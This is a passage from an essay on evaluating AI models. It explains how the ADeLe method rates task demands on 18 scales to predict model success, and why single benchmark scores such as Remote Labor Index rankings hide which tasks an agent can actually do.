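ADeLe, the method in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, starts from the tasks instead of the correlations between models. Of its 18 scales, 11 cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure difficulty that comes from how unusual a question is and how long it takes to answer. A separate number measures how hard the answer is to guess.

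GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, from 0 for no demand to 5 or above. For example, a well-known puzzle asks where Sally will look for her marble after Anne has moved it while Sally was away. This question may be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. As a rule of thumb, with each higher level, about a tenth as many people can answer a question, so one person in a hundred can answer a question at level 3 and one in ten thousand at level 5. The ratings agreed well with those of five human raters, although all five were among the paper's authors.

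In classical test theory, an item's difficulty is the share of a particular group that gets it right. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) contrasts this with ADeLe's written descriptions of each level, which do not change with the test takers, so a question at level 3 stays at level 3 when a stronger model is released.

To measure a model's ability on one scale, the evaluator selects questions on which no other demand is higher, then plots the model's success rate against the level of demand and fits a curve. The ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50 per cent. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, correctly answered 62 per cent of the 3,785 questions selected for natural science, and its ability on that scale is 4.3. If the evaluator repeated the hardest questions 500 times, the model's average would fall below 40 per cent, but its ability would still be 4.3.

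An evaluator can then compare a model's profile of 18 abilities with the demands of a new task. A small DeepSeek model had abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning. Typical questions in GSM8K, the school arithmetic benchmark, demand levels 2, 1 and 0 in these abilities, and the model scored 90.5 per cent. OlymMATH Hard, a set of olympiad problems, demands levels around 4 and sometimes 5, and the model scored 13.3 per cent.

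To make more precise forecasts, Zhou and the other researchers trained a separate statistical predictor for each of 15 language models, using each question's ratings and whether the model had answered it correctly. They measured how often a predictor gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. The predictors did this 84 per cent of the time for new questions from familiar tasks, 81 per cent for tasks left out of training, and 75 per cent for whole benchmarks left out of training. A model's average accuracy scores 50 per cent, the same as guessing, because it assigns every question the same chance. Any single general score has this weakness unless someone also knows how difficult each question is.

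The predictors also forecast absolute levels of success. The forecast probabilities differed from the actual success rates by an average of about two percentage points on unfamiliar tasks and about four on unfamiliar benchmarks. The law firm wanted this kind of information. The researchers obtained it for each model without using any other model's results, so ADeLe can measure an ability that every model has, which factor analysis misses.

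The profile alone is less useful to the hospital, because an ability marks the level of demand at which a model succeeds half the time, and the hospital needs a success rate above 99 per cent. Suppose two models both have an ability of 4.3, but as demands rise, their success rates fall along S-shaped curves with slopes of 2 and 4. The first model reaches 99 per cent only on questions at level 2.0 or below, and the second at level 3.2 or below. An evaluator who compared only their abilities would think them equally safe.

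### The assumption behind the scales

ADeLe does not use correlations across models, but it still makes an assumption about the task space. The ADeLe Team state openly that they assume all cognitive tasks, however many there are and however fast new ones appear, share "common grounds" and may reduce to a moderate number of basic capabilities. Spearman's answer to Green rested on a similar assumption.

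If a task makes a demand that none of the scales measures, the ratings will not reflect it. A model could then succeed at one task and fail at another that has identical ratings on all 18 scales. An evaluator could at least use such pairs to decide where to look for a missing scale, which a high correlation among existing benchmarks would not help with. The researchers expect to add scales over time and call their list a catalogue because it is not final.

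The two versions of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* differ on how much the choice of scales matters. The 2025 preprint reports that six of the scales predict success about as well as the full set, while the version in *Nature* reports that no subset came close. If six scales are enough, a missing scale may matter little for questions like those in the battery, but it could still matter a great deal for other kinds of work.

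The tests of ADeLe so far cannot settle this, because the unfamiliar benchmarks resembled the familiar ones in format. The researchers included only text questions with an objectively correct answer, and left out tasks that required long passages or allowed several valid answers. They attribute the weaker forecasts for new benchmarks mainly to combinations of demands that were rare in the training data. They may be right, but a demand that ADeLe doesn't measure would also weaken the forecasts. The battery has very few good questions at level 5 or above, and the most capable model in the study was OpenAI's o1. The method therefore needs harder questions before it can describe the leading models of late 2026.

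### What the Remote Labor Index adds to a ranking

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients have paid for, and measures how often the result is judged at least as good as a human professional's. Suppose one agent scores 40 per cent and two rivals score 20 per cent each.

This ranking puts the first agent ahead and the other two level. It would be the same if the scores were 4 and 2 per cent, when a client would be foolish to hire any of the three, or 98 and 95 per cent, when the choice between them would hardly matter. At 40 and 20 per cent, a client with ten typical projects can expect about four acceptable results from the leading agent and about two from either of the others. A client who needs nine should not rely on any of them without checking and repairing the work.

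A ranking also hides progress. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. It ranked first, as the leading agent in the example does, but with a sixteenth of that agent's score. For reasons like these, *ai benchmarking has a y axis problem* recommends tracking important milestones directly instead of combining them into one number, and comparing sample outputs side by side.

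Even the percentage doesn't show which projects an agent can do. The two rivals each succeed at 20 per cent of projects. A client who gave every project to both and picked the better result would get acceptable work on 20 per cent of projects if the rivals succeed at the same ones, and on 40 per cent if they succeed at entirely different ones. The leading agent's 40 per cent could also average near-certain success on one type of project with near-certain failure on another, so a client who needs only one type can't assume the figure applies.

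But such a client has an advantage over the designer of a general benchmark. A hospital can draw a random sample from its own discharge letters, whereas nobody has a list of all tasks to sample from. If the hospital draws 300 past letters at random and the model misreads none of them, it can be 95 per cent confident that the model would misread fewer than 1 per cent of the letters on file. It does not need to know the model's general score, or whether skill at reading discharge letters correlates with skill at anything else. It would have to repeat the test if it changed the model or began to write its letters differently.
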